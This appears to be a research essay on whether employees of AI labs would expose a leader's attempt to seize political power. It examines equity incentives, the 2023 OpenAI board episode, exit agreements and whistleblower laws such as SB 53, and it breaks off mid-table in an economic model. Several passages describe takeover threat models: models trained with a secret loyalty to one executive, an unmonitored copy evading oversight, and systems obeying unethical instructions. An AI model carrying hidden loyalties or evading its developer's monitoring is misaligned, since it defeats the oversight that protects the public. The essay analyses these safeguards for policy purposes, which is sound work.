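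A mission probably helps a leader more than it helps a would-be whistleblower while the scheme is ambiguous, because the leader gets to explain what each step is for. Once somebody sees something that no reading of the mission could justify, such as an order to hide a loyalty from the company's own auditors, the mission makes the betrayal worse, as it did at Theranos.

### The insider as a victim

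In the donation experiments, the person deciding is a bystander choosing whether to help strangers. In a power grab, an insider would also be a victim, because they, their children and their friends would live under whoever took power. A Theranos technician could avoid the company's blood tests, but a lab employee couldn't easily avoid a new government, especially one that might go on to dominate other countries. On this view, the victims are easier to picture than in almost any fraud, and an insider wouldn't need unusual concern for strangers to object.

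The argument is persuasive, particularly when applied to staff who would expect to be on the losing side. Self-interest also seems to motivate some ordinary whistleblowing. But an insider's share of the harm differs from a patient's in ways that could weaken the argument.

Stopping the scheme would protect everybody, including colleagues who kept quiet, but the person who spoke up would bear most of the consequences. Each of 50 informed people could sincerely want the scheme exposed and still hope that one of the other 49 would do it. An employee who talks to a reporter may also lose a job this month, whereas the loss of political freedom may come years later, or never if the scheme fails anyway. If the power grab is slow, with elections still taking place and the company still doing well, the employee may never feel like a victim.

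Insiders may not count themselves among the victims. Someone who admires the chief executive may expect him to rule well, and someone who owns part of the company may expect to get rich. The Volkswagen engineers who helped cheat emissions tests breathed the same air as everyone else, but that doesn't seem to have bothered them much. The comparison is unfair because the harm to each of them was tiny, but it shows that belonging to the affected group isn't enough to make people report. They also have to expect to lose more than they would gain by staying.

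No experiment described here required participants to accuse a leader who might soon run the country, over conduct that might be legal, while that leader and their own colleagues insisted that it would save the world. Donors gave up a few dollars for strangers, and most of the would-be whistleblowers reported a colleague, a fellow participant or a researcher with no lasting hold over them.

Researchers could test part of this cheaply with a laboratory game. A leader could secretly work towards the power to set everyone's pay for the remaining rounds, and any player who noticed could spend some of their own money to warn the rest. The experimenters could vary how many players knew, whether the leader had promised to use the power for the group's good, and whether a leader who won could punish the person who gave the warning. The stakes would be trivial compared with a real power grab, but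 the players deciding whether to warn the others would at least stand to lose if the leader succeeded.

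## Evidence on employees who own a share of the gains

If the leaders of an AI lab took control of the government, its employees would have to live under that government. But most employees also own shares in the lab, which could be worth a fortune if it came to dominate the economy. The closest research on whether owning shares keeps employees quiet is about companies accused of falsifying their accounts.

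### Stock options at companies that misreported

A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, so it gains value as the share price rises. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies give ordinary staff more options while they are misreporting their finances, and whether those options discourage whistleblowing. They used 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. They compared these companies with all those in a large database of executive pay that faced no such allegation, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016).

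Posner (2016), who summarised the study for a law firm's blog, gives the main averages.

| Companies | Options for ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Comparison companies, granted | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies, granted before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, granted during it | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, granted after it became public | 1.67% |
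| Misreporting companies with a whistleblower, granted during it | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies without one, granted during it | 2.44% |
| Misreporting companies with a whistleblower, total held by staff | 3.47% |
| Misreporting companies without one, total held by staff | 6.14% |

Companies where nobody blew the whistle had granted 78% more options than companies where somebody did. That percentage compares the size of the grants, not how often employees reported. Call and colleagues think managers used the options to keep employees quiet. False profits inflate the share price, so an employee who exposes them lowers the value of their own options.

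The difference in averages could have other explanations. Well over half the gap between misreporting companies and the comparison companies existed before the misreporting began, when the misreporting companies were already granting 2.17%. Fast-growing technology firms relied heavily on options in the 1990s and may also have been more tempted to exaggerate their results. Call and colleagues describe their evidence as circumstantial because they couldn't observe why anybody kept quiet. In a published discussion of the study, Sloan finds the evidence intriguing but puzzling in several respects.

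Options may also turn staff into participants. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies managed their earnings more after giving ordinary staff more options. They did this more through business decisions, such as when to spend money, than through accounting entries. On this reading, many of the employees who stayed silent were helping to manage earnings, rather than reluctantly keeping quiet in exchange for money.

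The usual selection problem works in the other direction, because companies where stock options kept everybody quiet are missing from the sample and might also be in the comparison group. Nearly all the cases also predate the SEC's bounties for tips, which began in August 2011.

How soon employees can sell their shares also seems to matter. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) in which unrestricted stock, which people can sell immediately, reduced whistleblowing compared with restricted stock, which they have to hold for a time. Someone who must hold shares for years will probably still own them when a fraud collapses, and so has a reason to want it stopped early. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* suggests that restricted stock may encourage reporting when whistleblowers can also earn a large reward.

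### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, Fortune (2023) reported that over 500 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned. Soon more than 700 had signed, threatening to join Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*). Altman was back by the night of 21 November, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

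Nothing suggests that Altman was attempting a power grab. But the board's job was to oversee him, and nearly the whole staff took his side against it. Money, loyalty and distrust of the board are the obvious explanations.

Employees had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation that April. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that the sale was in doubt, and Fortune considered it almost certain to fail unless Altman returned. After he did, Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the sale would go ahead and that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock. That would be about $1.4 million per employee if staff sold all of it. HRKatha,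 a human-resources news site, reported that employees got an extra month to decide. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises a Business Insider report that staff didn't want to work for Microsoft, partly because they feared losing money.

However, Microsoft had publicly offered to match their pay. OpenAI had also roughly doubled its workforce that year, so many of the signers probably had little equity to sell yet.

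Loyalty is just as plausible a motive. Tong and colleagues described the threat to quit as an act of solidarity with Altman, who had led the company through the success of ChatGPT. Some people may have signed mainly because their colleagues had. Fortune's writer also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter.

In the letter, employees complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations. An employee who didn't care about money or Altman could reasonably have concluded that the board was incompetent and about to wreck the company.

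All three motives favoured signing, so the letter can't show which of them mattered most. Damning evidence from the board, published while the share sale was still pending, would have been a better test, because employees would have had to choose between acting on the evidence and protecting the money they expected from the sale.

The board had evidence from insiders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who removed Altman, wrote the independent directors a memo of about 52 pages accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, according to his October 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Yet he signed the staff letter and said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. He had documents, a seat on the board and enough votes, but he reversed himself within days, when the company looked likely to fall apart. An employee who accused a lab's leader of a power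 grab would also have to expect the threat that the accusation would destroy the company.

### The 2024 exit agreements

A company can also directly threaten to take away employees' equity. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees faced an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned and which was probably worth millions of dollars.

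Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that he also said he hadn't known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he called it one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed running the company. Piper then published documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI said it would not cancel the equity of people who hadn't signed exit agreements.

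Daniel Kokotajlo had already refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He quit OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He later founded AI Futures Project, which published the OpenBrain scenario.

At least one person, Kokotajlo, put his freedom to criticise ahead of most of his wealth. However, he did this so that he could speak in future, and wasn't exposing a particular secret. Nobody knows how many others kept quiet because of the clause, since the agreement also forbade them to mention it.

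Silencing former employees matters because they are often the ones who talk. In *When Employees Speak Up*, Chen, Wang and Zheng (2026) studied 1,447 shareholder lawsuits filed between 2002 and 2022, of which 657 relied on confidential employee witnesses, mostly people who had left. Lawyers told the researchers that these witnesses were unpaid and feared retaliation even after leaving. Unlike whistleblowers, they came forward only once the public knew something was wrong, and they helped show whether managers had intended to deceive. They were more common at companies whose workforce had grown quickly, which Chen and colleagues attribute to newer staff being less loyal.

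### What lab staff own in 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the offering price of $83, its employees held about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million per person, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The average is misleading because early employees own far more. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, calculates that options awarded in 2024 on $1 million of stock would now, on average, cover stock worth about $66 million. The marketplace Hill estimates that 96% of staff hold more than $1 million in equity. The research firm Sacra, using a somewhat lower valuation, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees hold that much in vested equity. Both estimates come from models because the company didn't disclose individual holdings.

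OpenAI is still private. Altman said in September that it would not list in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready to list in 2027, according to Sostav's Russian-language report, *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*. In the meantime, staff can sell shares when the company arranges a sale. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* lists sales of $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in the latest round, at a valuation of $852 billion. Google DeepMind's staff instead receive shares in Alphabet, whose value depends on much besides the lab.

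Anthropic's employees held a larger stake through options alone than employees did in the 2016 study. They had around 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. That is about 10% of the company even if every option and restricted share is counted as already issued, compared with 6.14% at the misreporting companies where nobody spoke up. Because the exercise price is so low, each option is also worth nearly as much as a share.

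If employees with larger stakes are more likely to stay silent, Anthropic's staff have an unusually strong reason to do so. In the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, the share price fell by about 20% on average when the news broke. A fall of that size would cost Anthropic's employees about $46 billion in total, and they would know which colleague had spoken out.

A leader planning a power grab would first tell loyal staff, who have probably been at the lab for years and so tend to have the most equity. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, so most of its staff are newcomers, whom Chen and colleagues expect to be less loyal. But a leader would have little reason to tell them about the plan.

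### Staff who have already sold

Money that employees have already received has the opposite effect, because the company can't take it back by firing them. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to the headline of Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, and OpenAI's latest buyback came after that.

Losing the same amount by speaking up could ruin one employee but not another. For example, two employees might each own $8 million in shares, but one has $100,000 in savings while the other has $2 million from shares already sold. If speaking up cost them every share, the first would be left with about 1% of their wealth and might struggle to pay a lawyer. The second would still have 20%, enough to live on for many years.

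Wealth may not make people braver. Kokotajlo gave up most of what he had, while many richer colleagues said nothing in public. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, says very few people leave Anthropic, because they know what they would be giving up.

A listing gives employees some independence, because a former employee of a listed company can generally sell shares to anyone, whereas a private lab decides when shares can change hands and could exclude a critic. But the rules at Anthropic would make it hard to sell quickly. Staff other than founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the next results. After that, most need a trading plan that fixes the amount, price and date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days, according to Mint's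 *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The AI Futures scenario lasts about that long. Someone who had discovered a plot would also probably hold inside information, which would make it illegal to set up a new plan. They would have to disclose the plot before selling, probably after the share price had fallen.

### Whether the shares would keep their value

Shares are only worth having if the company has to honour them. Shareholders can sue a chief executive who cheats them, but a leader who controlled the courts could dilute their shares, stop paying dividends or confiscate the shares. A rational employee might therefore see a power grab as a threat to their wealth.

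Employees also have power now because the company needs them. The OpenAI letter worked because the lab would have been almost worthless without the 700 people who threatened to leave. Staff could make the same threat to stop a power grab, if they chose to. The threat would stop working once AI systems could do the research, and employees would then depend on the leader's generosity.

This gives staff a reason to act early, but the share price could mislead them. A lab that was automating its own research and winning government contracts would look like a very good investment, and its staff would be getting richer every month. They would have to realise that their wealth was insecure while the value of their shares was still rising. The leader could also promise his closest helpers something better than shares, such as a position in the new regime, although they couldn't enforce that promise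 either.

### The cost of exposing a company that works

Theranos's machine didn't do what the company claimed, so its shares were going to become worthless whatever the laboratory staff did, and exposure only made that happen sooner. An AI lab has real products and customers, and its shares might keep rising for years if everybody stayed quiet.

Suppose two employees each own $5 million in shares that they can't sell yet. One works for a fraudulent company with an 80% chance of collapsing before they can sell, so the shares are worth $1 million on average, and the employee would lose that $1 million by exposing the fraud. The other works for a lab with a 10% chance of collapse, so the shares are worth $4.5 million on average. If exposing the leader cut their value by 40%, the employee would lose $1.8 million, even though the lab survived. The numbers are invented, but they show how employees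 can lose more from exposure that only slows a company than from exposure that destroys a fraudulent one.

An employee who stays quiet to protect the share price might not be acting selfishly. Anthropic employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity and have the company add three shares for each one, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. If someone pledged $1 million in shares, the match would bring the total to $4 million, and a 40% fall in the share price would take $1.6 million from causes they care about. They could sincerely believe that staying quiet did more good.

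How far the shares would fall would depend on what happened next. If the board quickly replaced the leader and customers stayed, employees might lose very little, and investors might be relieved. If the government halted the lab's training runs while it investigated, a rival could overtake it. Employees couldn't know in advance which would happen, and in November 2023 many people at OpenAI believed the company might not survive losing Sam Altman.

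## What the law protects when no law has been broken

An employee willing to risk their shares will still want to know whether the company can punish them for talking. In much of the United States, that depends on whether the conduct they report is illegal.

California's general rule is typical. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, an employer may not retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of the law. Someone who reports accounts as forged is protected even if the accounts turn out to be genuine, as long as the suspicion was reasonable. The rule works well for fraud because fraud is already illegal, so the employee only has to recognise it.

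Many states have no whistleblower statute that covers every private employer. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) count 44 states whose courts let workers challenge firings that offend public policy, but the courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statute that the employer broke. Federal law protects whistleblowers in aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety, but has no whistleblower statute specific to AI companies. The closest substitute is securities law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at listed companies who report fraud, which helps American staff at Google DeepMind, whose parent Alphabet is listed, more than staff at OpenAI, which is still private. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report financial misconduct to the SEC, and can make them eligible for a reward.

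AI staff have already tried to bring safety concerns under these laws. In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the SEC about the company's restrictive agreements and argued that breaking public safety commitments misled investors. By the same logic, a chief executive who secretly escaped his board's control might be deceiving shareholders who had been told that the board supervised him. But Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument fails if the company made no commitments.

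### Which steps would be illegal

A power grab would probably involve some crimes, but an employee might see only the legal parts. The table gives a rough guide to American law.

| Step | Illegal? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a rival's or a government's computers | Yes | Federal law bans access without authorisation, but a chief executive can usually authorise his own use of the company's systems |
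| Paying an official for a decision | Yes | Prosecutors need evidence of an exchange; ordinary lobbying and campaign donations are legal |
| Selling the government a model with a hidden loyalty | Probably, as fraud | Whether the company misled the customer about what it was buying |
| Overthrowing the government by force | Yes | The crime of seditious conspiracy needs at least two people |
| Training a model to favour one person, for use inside the lab | Possibly not | Whether the company lied about it or broke its own published rules |
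| Keeping the strongest model for a few people | Usually not | Labs have ordinary security reasons to restrict access |
| Diverting computing power to a leader's project | Sometimes | Whether the board approved it, and whether he hid it |

Seditious conspiracy requires at least two people, and software isn't a person in law, so an executive who plotted only with AI systems might not be guilty of it, though he could still commit other crimes.

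Davidson and colleagues describe how legal steps could be enough to prepare a coup. In their scenario, a lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The system therefore obeys instructions that are unethical but legal, which could include planting a secret loyalty in its successor. A human engineer who reported that instruction would have trouble naming a law it broke.

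The clearest crimes in a power grab also tend to come last. Someone could hoard access to a model and shape its loyalties months before anyone hacks a ministry or sends drones to a parliament. A law that protects only reports of violations would therefore protect insiders most securely when the least time remained to act on their reports.

### California's SB 53

California has partly closed this gap. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, and must not make materially false statements about their compliance.

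Breaking these duties violates Californian law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, explains that any employee can therefore report a breach under the state's general whistleblower rule. This means an employee can safely accuse a lab of breaking a promise it made in its framework.

SB 53 also protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but only when they come from "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must be specific and substantial, and must result from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident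 in which the model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A power grab might not meet any part of this definition. Taking control of an elected government needn't kill anyone or destroy any property. If a chief executive directs an AI system to hack a ministry, his oversight takes the attack outside the definition, and closer supervision strengthens the case for excluding it. LawAI notes that this exclusion applies however large the attack.

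The third item may not cover a secret loyalty, because a model that obeys the chief executive is under the control of one of its users. The wording leaves room to argue that the developer is the company, and that a model secretly serving the chief executive has evaded the company's control. Even then, the employee would have to show a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which could matter if the scheme relied on a friendly president, as it does in the AI Futures scenario.

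Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and that the law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even in an emergency. The law also leaves out contractors, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

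### An engineer finds an unmonitored model

Suppose an engineer at a San Francisco lab is tracing an unexplained use of computing power and finds an unmonitored copy of the lab's strongest model running, which only the chief executive can use. She doesn't know what he is doing with it. She maintains servers and isn't on the safety team.

In California, her position depends on what the lab has published. If the lab promised in its framework to monitor all internal use of its strongest models, the secret copy violates the framework and therefore SB 53. She can report it to a government agency or to somebody with authority over her, and the general rule protects her even though she isn't a covered employee. If the framework lets senior executives approve exceptions, there may be no violation to report.

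She would then have to rely on the danger provision. LawAI thinks "covered employee" could mean anyone with information-security duties or only a few safety staff, and that a court may have to decide. Even if she qualified, she would have to identify a catastrophic risk. Her best argument might be that the copy lacked the usual safeguards against helping to make biological weapons. But she has no evidence that the chief executive wants such a weapon, and her real fear, that he is planning to escape all oversight, isn't one of the listed risks.

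SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those the report accuses. This would keep a complaint about the chief executive from reaching him, at least officially. But if only three engineers can see the server records, he could easily guess who had complained, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the reporter. A scheme as fast as the one in the AI Futures scenario could also be over before the quarterly report reached the board.

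The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's whistleblower provisions almost word for word and adds the state's emergency management agency to the places where a covered employee can report. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, which is more useful to this engineer. That older law protects any employee who in good faith reports a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. It has no threshold of 50 casualties and no list of things a model must do. She could tell a government agency, a supervisor or a board member. She would still have to explain why an unmonitored model endangers public safety, but she would have a much better chance of being protected.

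Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and must assess the company's internal controls. A competent auditor might ask who can switch off monitoring, and could then discover the secret copy without the engineer having to accuse anyone.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the amended text, Senate bill *S. 8828*, has no section on whistleblowers. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, says the original act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers, and that the March 2026 amendment removed this protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says it was removed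 earlier. Either way, the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 gives insiders no whistleblower protection of its own.

New York's general labour law helps more. According to LawAI, it covers contractors as well as employees, protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and can apply even when only one person is at risk of serious harm. As in Illinois, she would have to argue that an unmonitored model counts as such a danger.

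**European Union.** The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it. It protects contractors, former staff and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. A person can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

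The AI Act also describes dangers more broadly than SB 53 does. Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Secretly taking control of a government fits that description far better than it fits California's list. But the act mostly regulates models on the market and exempts research and development before release, so the lab could argue, perhaps successfully, that a private copy of an unreleased model is outside the rules. The engineer would also need a job in an EU country, since each member state puts the directive into its own employment law.

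**The proposed federal law.** Of the American options, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably help her most. A bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced it in 2025. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it would protect any employee who reports that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. It would be natural to describe one man's secret use of a system that could hack government networks as a danger to national security. The bill also covers security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model, and an unmonitored copy might count as one. However, Bullock and Arnold expect that it wouldn't protect highly speculative fears or disclosures to journalists.

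| Law | Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Who may receive the report | Would it protect the engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, general rule | Nobody; it covers violations | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Yes, if the copy breaks the lab's published framework |
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees, for catastrophic risks | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Probably not |
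| Illinois, general law | Any employee | Government agencies, supervisors, directors | Possibly |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | Not applicable | No |
| New York, general law | Employees and contractors | Supervisors and public bodies | Possibly |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Mostly covers breaches, broadly defined | The company, authorities, and sometimes the press | Possibly, unless the copy counts as research |
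| Federal bill, if passed | Any employee | Government officials, or people inside the company | Fairly likely |

Most of the leading American labs are headquartered in California, so many of their staff can rely on the laws in the first two rows. Neither Californian nor EU law covers Google DeepMind's staff in London. Britain's whistleblowing law protects reports of crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to anyone's health or safety, so it would raise similar questions.

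### Protection that arrives too late

Even a strong legal right does little good if it takes years to enforce. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. The federal labour department took nearly four years to investigate his retaliation complaint, and another three years passed before he gave a deposition. In the AI Futures scenario, the chief executive needs about two months for the power grab.

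SB 53 does better than this in some ways. A covered employee can ask a court for an early order against retaliation, and an appeal doesn't suspend it. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, according to LawAI, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit could cost the company more, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that the law's many qualifications will make litigation expensive and slow.

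In a fast scheme, the effect of these laws would therefore depend mainly on what employees already believed about them. An engineer who thought it was illegal to go to the attorney general might spend the first week looking for a lawyer instead of reporting. In a survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI worker said they knew of no government channels and thought using them would have broken their confidentiality agreement. SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, but a server engineer outside that group might never get the notice.

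Whoever receives the report also needs the authority to act on it. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An engineer could therefore follow the reporting procedure and keep her job without anyone investigating the chief executive.

### Whether federal law would displace the states

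Bullock and Arnold thought in mid-2025 that the federal whistleblower bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, though federal laws are hard to pass. At the end of March 2026, Cooley still described the states as regulating frontier AI in the absence of federal legislation. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

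The White House has been urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley. Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the House version of the whistleblower bill, led an earlier effort to do this, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Congress could override state laws and still protect whistleblowers, by replacing differing state rules with a national one. But it could also override the state rules and put nothing in their place.

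Losing SB 53 would hurt our engineer even if the override left ordinary employment law alone. California's general rule protects employees who report violations of the law, and her best argument was that the secret copy violated the framework SB 53 makes the lab follow. Without SB 53, the copy would no longer break any law she could point to.

SB 53's protections could also be weakened without a new federal law. The act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so a contract that put a lab's work under strict government secrecy might override some of those protections. Such contracts are likely if the leading labs become part of a national project, which is also when an outside check on their leaders would matter more.

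### The case for reporting dangers

The main argument for a broader standard is that law lags behind technology. Bullock and Arnold imagine a lab whose tests show that its new model could help plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the lab misrepresents the results and releases the model with safeguards its staff think are easy to get around. A creative prosecutor might find a crime after a disaster, but an employee who wanted to warn an agency beforehand couldn't be sure of any protection. SB 53 has since made part of this conduct illegal in California by barring large developers from lying about their frameworks. The argument still applies to a power grab, which hardly any AI law was written to address.

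The law already protects federal employees who report substantial and specific dangers, and railway workers who report hazardous conditions, even when no law has been broken. In a 2024 open letter, 13 current and former AI staff asked for a right to warn about risks that were not yet regulated, shortly after OpenAI's exit agreements became public. Wilson and colleagues would also protect reports that a company had broken its public commitments. This might be the most useful addition for exposing a power grab, because comparing a company's conduct with its promises is easier than proving that somebody intends to seize a government.

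Companies reasonably object that a disgruntled engineer could copy trade secrets, call them evidence of danger and take them to a competitor. Wilson and colleagues reply that whistleblowers often don't need to reveal trade secrets, because the finding that a model is dangerous may not count as one. They also note that the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose secrets in confidence to government officials or a lawyer, though not to rivals or the press.

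That reply is weaker when the conduct breaks no law, because the act's immunity covers disclosures made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the engineer gave an agency technical documents about a lawful but alarming use of a model, a whistleblower law that covers reports of danger might protect her job, but she could still face a trade-secrets claim. A broader standard would need to extend the immunity too, while still requiring her to give the documents only to officials or a lawyer.

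The other objection concerns unfounded reports. Researchers disagree about which AI systems are dangerous, so almost any decision at a lab could alarm somebody. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work might file a report to make dismissal harder. An executive who restricted access for a legitimate reason, such as a hunt for spies, could face an investigation that exposed the hunt. *More on SB 53* argues that even California's version has serious side-effects, and that the state already had significant protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it would protect.

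Some reports will be bad, but the law would limit the damage by requiring that whistleblowers reasonably believe what they report and that they report it confidentially. The SEC's programme has paid more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 whistleblowers since 2012, so an agency can sort useful tips from useless ones. But the SEC has investigated fraud for a long time and has clear rules to check a tip against. An official who received the engineer's report would have to judge whether a powerful man's private use of a computer was dangerous, which many agencies lack the expertise to do.

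Under a danger standard, she would also have to show that a threat to democracy is a threat to "public safety". Legislators could avoid this problem by making the early steps illegal. Davidson and colleagues recommend that labs audit models for secret loyalties, share information about how they use computing power, and build security that holds even against senior executives, and they want governments to require these measures. If the law required every copy of a top model to keep logs that no single person could switch off, the engineer could report that the logs were missing. She wouldn't need to know what the chief executive was planning, and the official who received her report could verify it by inspecting the server.

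## The insider's choice when the accused may come to control the state

An employee who reports an ordinary crime can expect the courts to keep working whatever happens to the complaint. If the accused is trying to take over the government, he may succeed and then control the courts, the police and the agency that received the report. Economists' models of whistleblowing can help show when this risk should stop a sensible person from reporting.

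### How economists model whistleblowing

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024) argues that American reward laws, such as the False Claims Act, work because people who report wrongdoing are making a rational economic decision, although most discussions of whistleblowing concentrate on its morality. *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) turns rival psychological theories of why employees report into simple rules of behaviour, then uses them to study how readily a regulator should act on tips and how severely it should punish wrongdoers. The best policy depends on which theory is right, but it generally doesn't impose the heaviest possible penalties or pursue every complaint, even when pursuing complaints costs nothing.

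A recent model of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) sets out the employee's decision explicitly. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, supposes that a hospital worker gains B if managers accept a report, pays a personal cost c for making it, and suffers a punishment P if they reject it. The worker reports only if the chance of acceptance is higher than:

(P + c) ÷ (B + P)

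If B is 10, c is 1 and P is 4, the chance has to be above 36%. If P rises to 20, the chance has to be above 70%. The formula fits a hospital, where managers can end a career but can't take over the courts. To fit a power grab, it also has to make the punishment depend on whether the accused wins.

### An illustrative model

The model below adds that possibility. It has six quantities:

- s is the chance that the attempt succeeds if the insider stays silent.
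- q is the chance that speaking stops an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, so the chance of success falls to s(1 − q) if the insider speaks.
- D is how bad success would be in the insider's eyes.
- G is the insider's share of the gains if they stay silent and the attempt succeeds.
- F is the cost of speaking if the attempt fails, such as a lost job or a lawsuit.
- S is the punishment for speaking if the attempt succeeds anyway.

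Staying silent is worth s(G − D) on average. Speaking is worth −s(1 − q)(D + S) − [1 − s(1 − q)]F. The insider should speak if the second amount is larger, which simplifies to:

sqD > sG + [1 − s(1 − q)]F + s(1 − q)S

The left side is the harm the insider expects to prevent, and the right side is what they expect to lose by trying to prevent it. Suppose the attempt has an even chance of success (s = 0.5), and set D = 100, G = 10, F = 5 and S = 80. S is large because a new ruler could imprison the insider or worse. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

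| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 30 | 15 |
| Gains given up | 5 | 5 |
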